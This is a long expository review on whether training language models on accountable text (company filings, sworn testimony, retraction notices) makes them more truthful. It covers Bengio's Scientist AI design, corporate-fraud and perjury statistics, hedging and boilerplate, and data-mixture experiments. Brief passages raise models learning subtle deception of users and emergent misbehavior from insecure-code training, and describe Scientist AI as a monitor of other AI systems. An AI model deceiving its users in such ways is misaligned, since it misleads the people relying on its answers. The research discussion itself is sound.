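The persona hypothesis can also support the case for accountable text. Truthful writers on the web have little in common on the surface, and an accurate post about bicycle repair can look just like a wrong one. Accountable text has visible marks that occur in many fields, such as oaths, certifications, signed corrections and figures with a stated basis. A model could learn that writers who use these marks tend to be right, and later training could then teach it to answer everyone as such a writer would.

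The features that mark a text as a company filing also mark it as the work of corporate lawyers. Nearly all filings deal with business, so "writes about business in legal prose" predicts them as well as "is careful about the truth" does, and next-token prediction does not favor the broader description. The arithmetic world was different because the model had seen A and B tell the truth about the same operator on which it had to guess for G. Annual reports rarely take a position on vaccines, so they give a model little comparable evidence on that subject.

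A model trained only on filings therefore seems more likely to learn the corporate voice than to learn to be careful. A mixture of testimony, scientific corrections and filings has a better chance of teaching care, because care is one of the few things that such documents share. A developer could check what a model had learned by asking it the same medical questions twice, once in conversational wording and once under the heading of an annual report. If its answers improved only under the heading, it would have learned the corporate voice.

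One test of this kind might not settle much, because personas are less stable than the hypothesis implies. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate versions saved during pretraining. They gave each version about a hundred harmless facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, phrased as if the figure were answering questions. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the larger model named Hitler about 90% of the time. But when a question required a further step, such as naming his doctor, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

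The models' judgments of truth were unstable in the same way. Wen and colleagues showed the models examples that were obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on claims where the obvious answer is wrong, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, although their scores on ordinary benchmarks were steady. Training on insecure computer code also made some versions more inclined to bad behavior in general and others slightly less so. An experimenter who continued pretraining a single saved version on accountable text could therefore find a general gain in truthfulness, or none, depending on which version they picked.

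### Recording who said what

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, draws the stronger conclusion that if a model learns to imitate speakers, finding it a better speaker to imitate doesn't solve the problem. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system called Scientist AI that estimates what is true instead of continuing text. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design.

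Its first step, contextualization, rewrites every training item as one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a "communication act", a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025, and that record is true even though the claim is false.

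This sorting does not depend on the penalty an author faced. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) counted even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. Sworn testimony would become a record that a witness testified to something, and a certified filing would become a record of what the company reported.

Whether the claim is true then becomes a hidden variable, something that the system never observes but has to estimate. Whenever the data contain a record that someone claimed x, the system must consider the truth of x as one possible explanation for the record. Other explanations might be that the speaker was mistaken or wanted to sell something. For a single claim, Bayes' rule gives

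odds that x is true = prior odds × P(source claims x | x is true) ÷ P(source claims x | x is false)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone speaks. If an executive would certify it 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the certification raises its probability from 50% to 90%. If an anonymous promoter would post it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the post alone raises its probability from 50% to only 60%. If ten websites copy the promoter's post, a system that takes their source into account keeps the probability at 60%, whereas a model that matches frequencies counts ten more mentions.

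So accountability still matters in this design, as information about how far to trust a source. Bengio and colleagues keep the author, venue and date in each record so that the system can weight sources by their reliability. A developer would not need to give filings a larger share of the data, as long as there were enough of them for the system to learn how often such claims prove true. The system could also correct for a predictable bias. If executives always exaggerate by the same amount, as in Bertomeu and Cheynel's simplest case, the best explanation of a reported figure is that the true figure is smaller.

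The Predictor, the part that answers questions, takes a statement and returns a probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets 0.05. Asking what someone would say about x returns roughly what an ordinary language model would produce, while asking whether x is true is supposed to return the system's own estimate. A second component, the Explainer, suggests hidden facts that might be relevant to the answer, and the Predictor can average over them.

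### What the paper proves and what it assumes

The ideal answer to a query is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows exactly from the data and a set of starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it approximates this probability without regard to the effects of its answer.

One of the paper's proofs shows that, with enough training, the Predictor's confident mistakes become vanishingly rare among the questions that users ask. A confident mistake here means giving a statement more than 95% when the ideal answer is below 90%, or less than 5% when the ideal answer is above 10%. Every such mistake is a gap of more than five percentage points between the Predictor and the ideal answer, and the paper assumes that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare as training continues. The result depends on that assumption, which nobody has yet confirmed for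 a working system.

The paper also assumes that facts about the world will usually be the best explanation of what people say. A single fact about a chemical compound can account for claims in many papers and languages, while a theory about who tends to say what needs a separate explanation for each. This is plausible for chemistry but less so for a myth that everyone repeats, since "people believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" explains the web pages as simply as "knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" does. The Predictor would need other evidence to distinguish between the two explanations, such as X-rays of people who crack their knuckles. Krestnikov's small models had much the same difficulty when the false answers followed a single consistent rule.

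A further assumption is that "x is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the system, even on subjects where the data contain hardly any direct measurements. It could instead come to mean something like "experts would say x", and the Predictor would again be imitating speakers. When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hard, Bengio named this kind of drift, which he had arguments against but couldn't completely rule out. The paper proposes tests for it, such as checking that the system still distinguishes "x is true" from "someone claimed x" when the experimenter paraphrases, translates or contradicts x.

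The central theorem is about safety rather than truthfulness. It says that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with a similar training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million. The theorem assumes C is finite. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which nothing in the training rewards, but they don't prove it. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary honest mistakes.

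### From requirements to a working system

The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Someone still has to write software that goes through trillions of tokens and determines who said what and which few records count as fact. This requires less judgment than filtering the web for truth, because anything doubtful is labeled a communication act by default. But wrongly labeling a statement as fact is a serious error, because the system treats every factual record as certain.

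LawZero's July 2026 announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. Later that month, LawZero received computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). The Predictor isn't meant to start from an existing language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning one on contextualized data as an early test. A useful comparison would be a copy of the same model trained on the same documents without the rewriting.

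Other researchers have begun to ask whether ordinary models already have some of the properties this training is supposed to produce, such as consistency between direct and indirect answers. Suppose a model puts the chance that a company is committing fraud at 10%, and the chance that it will have to restate its accounts at 80% if it is committing fraud and 5% if it isn't. The chance of a restatement must then be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5%, so a model that gives 30% when asked directly contradicts itself. *Latent Coherence* (2026) applies a test of this kind to current frontier models, using hidden facts that the models have to infer from evidence in the prompt. It cites earlier work in which language models broke even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

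According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will first be used to monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

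## How truthful accountable text is, and how it is skewed

Accountable text can make a model more truthful only if the text itself is fairly truthful, which is hard to check. Apparently nobody has checked a random sample of sworn answers, certified reports and journal corrections sentence by sentence and done the same for ordinary web pages. Researchers have mostly counted the falsehoods that were discovered. For company filings, they have also estimated how many went undiscovered.

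### Fraud in company filings

Undetected fraud leaves no court case or enforcement action to count. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, and it collapsed soon after Enron's fraud came out that autumn. Its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely, as did journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

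If Andersen's clients had been cheating about as often as other companies, and the new scrutiny exposed all of it, then

share of frauds normally caught = exposure rate at other companies ÷ exposure rate at former Andersen clients

The sample had 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. By the end of 2003, about 14% of the Andersen group had restated their accounts because of misreporting that began before the scandal, compared with about 5% of the rest. The ratio of the second rate to the first was 0.34. For frauds that auditors exposed, the ratio was 0.29, but there were only 21 of those. The best combined estimate is that a third of frauds normally come to light (95% confidence interval 24–45%). By 2004–2006 the two groups no longer differed significantly, so Andersen's clients probably weren't just a worse set of companies.

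Dividing the observed rates by a third gives an estimate of the true rates. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were allegedly committing securities fraud that later came to light, which implies a true rate of about 10%. In the same average year, 13.5% were misreporting in ways that later led to a restatement, which implies a true rate of about 41%. Both estimates are minimums, because some of the cheating at Andersen's clients surely stayed hidden.

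"Fraud" here is a loose term. The companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent, and a restatement may correct an honest misreading of the accounting rules. The rates could well be lower now, because the period includes the dot-com boom, when cheating was unusually common, and more than half of it came before executives had to certify their reports.

The share of sentences made false by fraud is smaller than the share of companies that commit it. If one annual report in ten is fraudulent, and 40 of the 2,000 sentences in a fraudulent report are false, then fraud makes only 0.2% of all the sentences false. A model trained on the whole collection would be trained mostly on true statements about subjects such as leases and office locations. But the false statements are concentrated in revenue and profit, the figures most people consult a filing for.

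Wang and Levy put known frauds in a separate split, but this removes less fraud from the rest of the data than it may seem to, because the split relies on SEC enforcement actions. Dyck and colleagues estimate that the SEC's accounting actions normally catch at most about half of the misconduct they target. Between 2001 and 2014, the SEC issued about 54 accounting enforcement releases a year, while investors brought about 220 class actions a year.

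### Filed and furnished

Companies don't face the same liability for everything they send the SEC. They usually announce quarterly results in a press release and attach it to a Form 8-K, the form for unscheduled news. Under the instructions to the SEC's *Form 8-K*, a company "furnishes" this release instead of "filing" it, unless it chooses to file. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act lets investors sue over a false statement in a filed document and requires the defendant to prove good faith, but it doesn't apply to furnished material. The same exemption covers news that a company furnishes so that all investors hear it at once.

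Furnishing lowers the penalty but doesn't remove it, because Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, still applies. Investors who sue under that rule must prove that the company lied or was reckless. Section 18 suits are rare anyway, because investors must show that they relied on the particular statement. It may matter more that an 8-K needs no certification. A company can describe a quarter first in a cheerful release that no executive has certified, and later in a report that two executives have certified.

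The duplication figures in *BeanCounter* imply that 8-Ks supply about 17 billion of its tokens, compared with 10.9 billion for annual reports and their attachments. Wang and Levy don't separate furnished text from filed text. A developer could do so fairly easily, because the exemption covers only Item 2.02, where companies report results, and Item 7.01, where they make simultaneous disclosures.

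The balance may soon shift toward uncertified text. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three. SEC chair Paul Atkins noted in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that the change would not affect earnings releases, because companies decide how often to publish them. A company that switched would write less certified text but could publish as many press releases as before.

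### Why penalties teach guarded speech

A more basic objection to accountable text is that penalties change what people are willing to put in writing. An author can avoid a lawsuit over a provable falsehood by telling the truth, but also by being vague or leaving the matter out. On this view, a language model trained on such text would learn to make guarded statements that are hard to prove false and tell the reader little. Kartik's model of lying costs allows for such evasion, and US law does a good deal to encourage it.

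In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company that owned storage terminals for heavy fuel oil. They argued that SEC rules had required it to discuss how a new international limit on sulfur in ship fuel threatened demand for the oil. The Supreme Court held that silence alone can't support a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even where another rule requires disclosure. Investors can still sue over a half-truth, a statement made misleading by what it leaves out, so a company is safer saying nothing about fuel oil than giving a misleadingly partial account.

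The SEC made a similar distinction in its 2004 rules for Form 8-K. For certain events, a company that fails to report does not violate the main anti-fraud provision, though the SEC can still punish it for missing the deadline. This protection does not cover material misstatements in the reports a company does file.

Courts also tolerate vagueness. The insurer Cigna told investors in general terms that it had policies for complying with health-care rules. Regulators then found serious violations, and investors sued. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit, largely because the assurances were too generic for anyone to rely on. A precise claim, such as "every Cigna plan passed its last inspection," would have been much riskier.

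The legal protection for forecasts, or "forward-looking statements", is called a safe harbor. A company can qualify by labeling the forecast as such and including meaningful warnings. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, it is also protected if the investor fails to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Either defense is enough, so the statute, read literally, protects a manager who knows that a forecast is false, as long as the warnings are good enough. Horwich, in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, examines whether Congress intended this. Most courts have accepted the literal reading.

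The statute counts plans, objectives and the assumptions behind a forecast as forward-looking statements, and it creates no duty to update them. It doesn't protect forecasts in financial statements, initial public offerings or the registration documents of investment funds, and it doesn't stop the SEC from suing. Fund documents are one of the four largest categories in *BeanCounter*, so the same optimistic forecast can carry a real penalty in one part of the dataset and almost none in another. In an ordinary annual report, a company risks less by making an unfounded forecast than by misreporting its revenue.

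Companies put many of their warnings in a section called "risk factors". In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled voting in 2005 to require this section in annual reports. He had expected two or three pages on what worries managers most. It is now one of the longest sections in the average report, and he described it as "written by lawyers for lawyers". When the SEC began requiring a summary for sections over fifteen pages in 2020, many companies kept the long version and added a summary at the top.

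Companies may have good reason to write long, generic risk factors, even though official guidance tells them not to and investors dislike them. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that courts and SEC reviewers were less likely to judge such disclosures inadequate. This is probably the best evidence for the guarded-speech view, because it links generic wording to a legal benefit.

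But there is also evidence that the threat of lawsuits can make companies more forthcoming when a specific, up-to-date warning is their best defense. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies that faced different risks of being sued. Those at greater risk disclosed more risk factors, revised them more from year to year and wrote them more readably. The difference was clearest while disclosing risk factors was still voluntary and companies did it to gain the protection of the safe harbor.

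The law punishes some omissions too. In an earlier sample of securities frauds that Dyck and colleagues describe, 35% of the violations were failures to disclose an underlying legal violation. Sotheby's, for example, had been fixing prices with its rival auction house Christie's. None of its accounting figures were wrong, but shareholders sued because it hadn't told them how much of its revenue depended on the price-fixing.

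Wang and Levy themselves warn that a filing can comply with the rules "while being subtly misleading", because companies want to present a particular image of their business. They add, speculatively, that a model trained on such text might learn to deceive its users in ways that are hard to detect. It seems more likely that the model would learn to answer awkward questions as a corporate lawyer would, which is a milder problem and requires no intention to deceive.

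### Witnesses under oath

There is no equivalent of the Arthur Andersen study for sworn testimony. The best-known figures come from the National Registry of Exonerations, which lists more than 3,600 people convicted in US courts and officially cleared since 1989. Roughly six in ten cases involved perjury or a false accusation, and about a quarter involved a mistaken identification. These figures can't be applied to trials in general because the Registry covers only wrongful convictions. It also counts false accusations that weren't made under oath.

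A rough estimate is possible for death sentences. Samuel Gross and colleagues calculated in 2014 that at least 4% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. If six in ten of those wrongful convictions also involved perjury or a false accusation, then such lies played a part in at least 2.4% of death sentences. This estimate excludes lies told in cases where the verdict was right.

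Honest mistakes may damage the record as much as lies do, and perjury law does not cover them. In a police lineup, a witness sees one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Gary Wells and colleagues (2020) combined 11 studies of real lineups. Witnesses picked the suspect 41% of the time and a filler 24% of the time, so more than a third of those who picked anyone picked an innocent person. The police do not charge fillers, but a witness who picks an innocent suspect may sincerely repeat the mistake under oath in court.

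Eyewitnesses are often surer at trial than they were before it. For *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett read the trial transcripts of people whom DNA evidence later cleared. Eyewitnesses testified in 161 of the cases, and nearly all of them were certain in court. In 57% of those cases, the transcript showed that a witness had been unsure earlier. A model trained on these transcripts would learn from confident but wrong statements, with few of the earlier doubts.

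Expert witnesses have overstated their certainty as well. In 2015 the FBI reported on a review of old trials in which its examiners had testified about hairs they compared under a microscope. In 257 of the 268 trials where this testimony helped to incriminate the defendant, the examiner made statements that went beyond what the science could support. The examiners testified under oath and were open to cross-examination, but defense lawyers seldom knew enough to challenge them, and it took DNA testing to show how unreliable the comparisons were.

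Witnesses who want to avoid both a lie and an admission can say that they don't remember. When Attorney General Alberto Gonzales testified to the Senate in April 2007 about the firing of several US attorneys, he said this or something similar more than 60 times. A prosecutor who wants to convict someone of perjury for such an answer has to prove that the person did remember, which is rarely possible. A special prosecutor later investigated the affair and brought no charges. Training on such answers could teach a language model to admit ignorance, which would improve its calibration, or to claim ignorance whenever a question is awkward.

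Trials also bring out conflicting testimony by design. If one driver swears that the light was red and the other swears that it was green, at least one of them is wrong, but the transcript doesn't mark which. A jury's verdict may settle the matter, but it usually appears in a separate document, without reasons. A model that matches frequencies would give the two versions about equal weight. A model that infers what kind of person is speaking would get little help from the style, because both drivers are answering lawyers' questions in the same courtroom.

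Sworn testimony can be skewed in these ways and still be mostly true, because witnesses spend much of their time on names, dates, addresses and job titles, which the two sides seldom dispute. Sworn statements are least reliable on the few questions that the trial is about.

### Retractions and failed replications

Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, mostly because one publisher was withdrawing fraudulent articles. That is still a small share of the millions published each year, and *Nature* put the retraction rate for 2022 at a little over 0.2%.

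Published findings look much less reliable when researchers try to replicate them by repeating the experiments. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and got a statistically significant result in 36% of them, although 97% of the originals had reported one. The rate was higher for social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, where Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) replicated 13 of 21. In cancer biology, Timothy Errington and colleagues (2021) found that 46% of the effects they tested met most of their criteria for replication.

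A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, because the second team may have made a mistake or used different conditions. But even if half of the failures are misleading, the rate of unreliable results in these fields is many times the retraction rate. Most of the scientists involved believed their results and did nothing that anyone would punish. Their colleagues rarely hold it against them when an honest finding fails to replicate.

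A correction or retraction notice is more accountable than the paper it corrects, since editors know that the authors and perhaps their lawyers will read it closely. Its central claim, that a result is unreliable, is usually correct, but the reasons it gives are less dependable. Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall (2012) compared several hundred notices with other records, such as reports of misconduct investigations, and found that about one in six retractions previously attributed to error was due to fraud. The wording is guarded here too, because an editor who writes "the data are unreliable" runs less risk of a libel suit than one who writes that the author made them up.

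Retraction notices don't stop people from using the retracted work. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted article after its retraction. Only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and other colleagues found that researchers were still citing a clinical trial of a nutritional supplement 11 years after its retraction for falsified data, and nearly all of them treated the trial as sound.

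In a model's training data, accountable text that repeats an error therefore often outnumbers the correction. Corrections are also scarce. The Retraction Watch database lists more than 60,000 retractions. At 300 tokens each, 60,000 notices would total 18 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the size of *BeanCounter*. This scarcity is unfortunate if, as the persona hypothesis suggests, text that contradicts a widely repeated claim is the most useful for teaching truthfulness.

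### What a model would inherit

A model trained on accountable text would pick up its writers' habits and the limits of what they write about, even if every sentence were true. Some of these affect truthfulness less than candor, which here means volunteering what the listener would want to know, including facts that nobody has asked for or has a legal right to. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, inferred from the content of the text because no experiment seems to have isolated these effects.

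| Skew | Truthfulness | Calibration | Candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Higher on business, little change elsewhere | Little change | Little change |
| Social groups | Lower for groups it rarely covers | Lower for the same groups | Little change |
| Period | Lower on current facts | Lower if the text has no dates | Little change |
| Formality | Little change | Little change | Somewhat lower |
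| Repetition | Could go either way | Lower | Lower |
| Hedging | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Silence | Higher for each statement, lower for the overall picture | Lower | Much lower |

Accountable text covers some topics much more than others. The biggest sources of text in *BeanCounter* are banks and other financial firms, followed by business services, drug companies and chip makers. Testimony covers a wider range of life, but only when something has gone wrong. Even then the selection is narrow, because only about 2% of federal criminal defendants in the United States go to trial. A developer who combined filings and transcripts would have plenty of text about loan agreements and crimes such as armed robbery, but very little about everyday subjects such as cooking.

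**Social groups.** Among the filings in *BeanCounter* that contain personal pronouns such as "he", "she" or "they", 49% use forms of "he" and 30% use forms of "she". Nearly 80% of filings mention a nationality, usually American, while 0.3% mention a sexual orientation. For nearly all the common terms for particular groups, sentences in the filings have toxicity scores 59–89% lower on average than similar sentences from the web. But a filing can be polite about a group and still contain almost no information about it. A model trained on this text might well assign too high a probability to an unnamed executive being a man.

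A statement such as "We have 12,000 employees" may have been true when the company filed it and false a year later, and no law requires the company to update the old report. *BeanCounter* records to the second when each document became public. If the developer keeps that date in the training text, the model can learn which year each headcount belongs to. Without the date, a company's headcounts from across the dataset's 28 years seem to contradict each other.

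**Formality.** Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, found that annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. By 2013, according to a summary of the study called *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the median report required 21.6 years of education to read comfortably, roughly a doctorate. Such prose can be accurate without informing most readers. Models seem to learn it quickly. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, continued the pretraining of two small models on 400 million tokens of filings. Most of their gains in predicting such text came within the first 200 million tokens, which he attributes to how regular the language is. He thinks further text mainly refines a model's terminology and phrasing.

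**Repetition.** The median annual report in 2013 also contained about 3,300 words repeated word for word from its other sections. Mutual funds reuse even more. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* examined more than 23,000 fund filings from 2011 to 2022 and found that about 80% of the language on investment strategy and main risks was recycled from one year to the next. The paper defends the practice, and reuse doesn't make a statement like "you could lose money by investing in the fund" false.

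Copying between companies is more worrying. Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard studied Covid-19 disclosures by about 3,000 companies from 2020 to 2023. In a passage that appears in Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*, they describe "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures. Training could easily treat these copies as independent agreement. If 500 companies have the same sentence about supply chains because their lawyers copied it from one early filing, the model is trained on one opinion 500 times, and its confidence will reflect all 500 copies. Removing duplicate documents doesn't solve the problem, because the copied sentences are in documents that otherwise differ.

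**Hedging.** A sentence with "may" or "could" in it is hard to falsify, so a model that hedges more will produce fewer false statements, but its hedges may not carry any information. Risk factors in company filings use the same few words for an earthquake that will probably never happen and for a lawsuit that the company expects to lose. In a more serious case, Facebook was still telling investors in its filings that someone might misuse its users' data more than two years after it learned that someone had. It agreed in 2019 to pay $100 million to settle the resulting SEC charges. "Could" in this text can therefore describe anything from an event that will almost certainly never happen to one that already has. A model that learned to hedge this way would sound cautious about everything, and users could not tell from its wording which answers to doubt.

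Accountable text also contains better examples of how to express uncertainty. Facebook's estimate that about 11% of its accounts were duplicates has a stated basis, as does a confidence interval in a scientific paper. Such passages could teach a model to match its confidence to the evidence. A developer who wanted better calibration would do well to increase their share of the training data and cut the risk factors, even though both can appear in the same certified document.

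The most serious gap in accountable text is what nobody had to write down. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) measured this gap in medicine, using 74 antidepressant trials that drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies must give the FDA the results of all the trials they run to support an application, but they could choose which ones to publish in journals. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), while 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive (94%). Of the 36 trials the FDA did not judge positive, the companies left 22 unpublished and presented 11 as successes.

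Antidepressants beat a placebo in almost all the trials reported in journals, but in only about half of those in the FDA's reviews, so a model trained on the journals would overestimate how often the drugs succeed. Scientists and companies faced penalties for fabricating data in either place, but only the FDA required them to submit the trials in which the drug failed. A developer who cares about candor may therefore do better to choose text written under an obligation to report everything than text written under a penalty for errors.

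An obligation to publish results still has to be enforced. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,200 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% overall, and the government had not yet fined anyone for failing to report.

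## What experiments on the mix of training text have measured

The most direct way to measure how accountable text affects a language model is to train the model on it and test it before and after. Wang and Levy did this with two small models, continuing the pretraining of each on 1 billion tokens sampled across the years from their own collection of company filings. Pythia-1.4B had been pretrained on the Pile, an open dataset of 22 sources ranging from web pages to court opinions. Phi-1.5 had been pretrained largely on synthetic text in the style of textbooks.

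| Test | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 5.8% → 3.9% | 2.2% → 1.8% |
| Names in financial agreements (F1 score) | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Sentiment of financial news (F1 score) | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 11.3% → 11.3% | 17.0% → 12.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.0% → 26.7% | 27.3% → 24.8% |
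| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 31.7% → 31.4% | 33.5% → 31.2% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 35.0% → 36.5% | 34.0% → 34.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 24.0% → 23.8% | 20.5% → 19.3% |

Toxicity in the models' output fell by about a third for Pythia and 18% for Phi. Wang and Levy suggest that the models learned from civil disagreements in the filings, such as an exchange between PepsiCo's chief executive and a shareholder. A more important reason may be that filings contain hardly any insults to imitate. The finance gains are small, and one of the two finance tests uses sentences from agreements filed with the SEC, the same kind of text as the training data.

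Questions on MMLU-Pro, one of the general benchmarks, usually have ten possible answers, so guessing gets about 10%. Phi started at 17.0% and fell most of the way to that level, while Pythia started only slightly above it. Phi's developers had chosen its original text to teach general knowledge, and training on a billion tokens about loan agreements and similar subjects may have overwritten some of that knowledge. GPQA has four options, and all the scores on it are close to the 25% that guessing gives.

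But further training on any text can make a model forget things. Wang and Levy compared the new models only with the originals, not with copies trained on another billion tokens of ordinary web text, so it isn't clear how much of any change came from the filings. They trained each model only once because repeated runs would have cost too much. They also reported no test of truthfulness or calibration.

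Ponnock trained two Llama models on 400 million tokens of filings and checked for forgetting. Loss on Wikipedia text changed by only about 0.01 while loss on filings fell, which suggests the models kept their general command of English. But he measured only loss, and an average over millions of tokens can stay flat while the answers to particular questions change.

### Adding and removing other sources

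For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole Pile and nine more on versions that each left out one kind of text. They then gave all ten the same further training in question answering and tested them on 27 sets of questions. The table shows how some of the scores differed from those of the model trained on the whole Pile.

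| Text removed | Data left | All questions | Biomedical | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 73% | −4.8% | −4.6% | −5.9% |
| Books | 93% | −2.7% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Biomedical text (PubMed) | 85% | −1.2% | −5.8% | −1.5% |
| Legal text | 91% | −0.6% | +0.4% | +0.8% |
| Other academic text | 87% | +0.2% | −0.9% | +2.2% |
| Social text | 99% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +3.5% |

Removing legal or academic text hardly changed the overall scores, while removing web pages lowered the scores on every group of questions, including the academic ones. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the web covers enough subjects to make up for a missing specialist source. The smaller differences are probably noise. For example, the model trained without social text did 3.5% better on academic questions, which is hard to explain when social text was only about 1% of the data.

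These sources also only roughly approximate accountable text. Much of the legal text is court opinions, which quote sworn testimony but are written by judges, who risk being reversed rather than penalized if they get a fact wrong.

The same researchers tested a common type of quality filter, which scores web pages by how closely they resemble sources such as Wikipedia and books. Dropping the lowest-scoring 9% of a cleaned web dataset raised question-answering scores by 2.5% on average, but dropping more than half of it raised them by only 0.7%. Models trained on the filtered text were also more likely to produce toxic text. The filter gives PubMed papers low scores, so it seems to measure resemblance to an encyclopedia more than accuracy.

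A training mixture chosen by an algorithm can contain almost no legal or scientific text. In *REGMIX*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 tiny models on random mixtures of the Pile's sources. They used the results to fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixture, then searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. That mixture was 87% web pages. Court opinions made up 0.1%, compared with 4.9% in the mixture the Pile's creators chose by hand, and full-text biomedical papers made up 0.3%, compared with 13.6%.

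A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 47.3% on a set of ordinary benchmarks when trained with the algorithm's mixture, 46.8% with web pages alone, and 45.1% with the hand-made mixture. The algorithm's mixture favored web pages mostly because Liu and colleagues had set the algorithm to minimize loss on them. The benchmarks test skills such as common sense and reading comprehension, not truthfulness. The same method could be used with a different target, such as a calibration score, but models with 1 million parameters know so little that their answers to factual questions would be almost meaningless.

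### Truthfulness scores

Meta replaced much more of the web text in 2022, when it built Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters, on a corpus that was about 84% academic text by Longpre and colleagues' count. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model correctly answered 26% of the questions in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. OPT, Meta's larger general model, which had a good deal of Reddit text in its training data, got 21%. Random guessing gets about 23%.

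With 817 questions, a gap of five points is probably not due to chance, but it is small for such a drastic change in training text. Galactica's developers concluded that training data can't be the only reason language models do badly on the test. However, scientific papers rarely mention topics like knuckle-cracking, so the model may have lacked the true answers as well as the myths. Its pretraining data also included task prompts, and the developers did not separate their effect from that of the scientific text.

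Galactica improved with size, unlike the models that Lin and colleagues tested. Its score rose from 19% for versions with up to 6.7 billion parameters to 24% at 30 billion and 26% at 120 billion. One would expect this improvement if the training text contained fewer misconceptions to learn.

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and closed it three days later. According to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*, Meta closed it because the model was producing false information. Users had got it to write a history of bears in space, for example. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, described the output as "alarmingly plausible nonsense". The model's mistakes were harder to spot because it had learned to write like a scientist.

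Galactica was also less toxic than comparable models, so training on scientific papers and training on filings had similar effects on tone. There is weak evidence that training on papers made a model more truthful, and no evidence that training on filings did.

More recent mixture studies have measured how many facts a model can recall. *TiKMiX* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the mixture during training by estimating how much each kind of text helps. Models trained on its mixtures answered 17.7–17.9% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 16.5–16.9% for models trained on mixtures chosen by loss. So the mix of training text can change recall a little. But Joshi and colleagues found that training on true trivia answers did not make models more truthful on questions with a popular wrong answer, so better recall may not improve truthfulness on those questions either.

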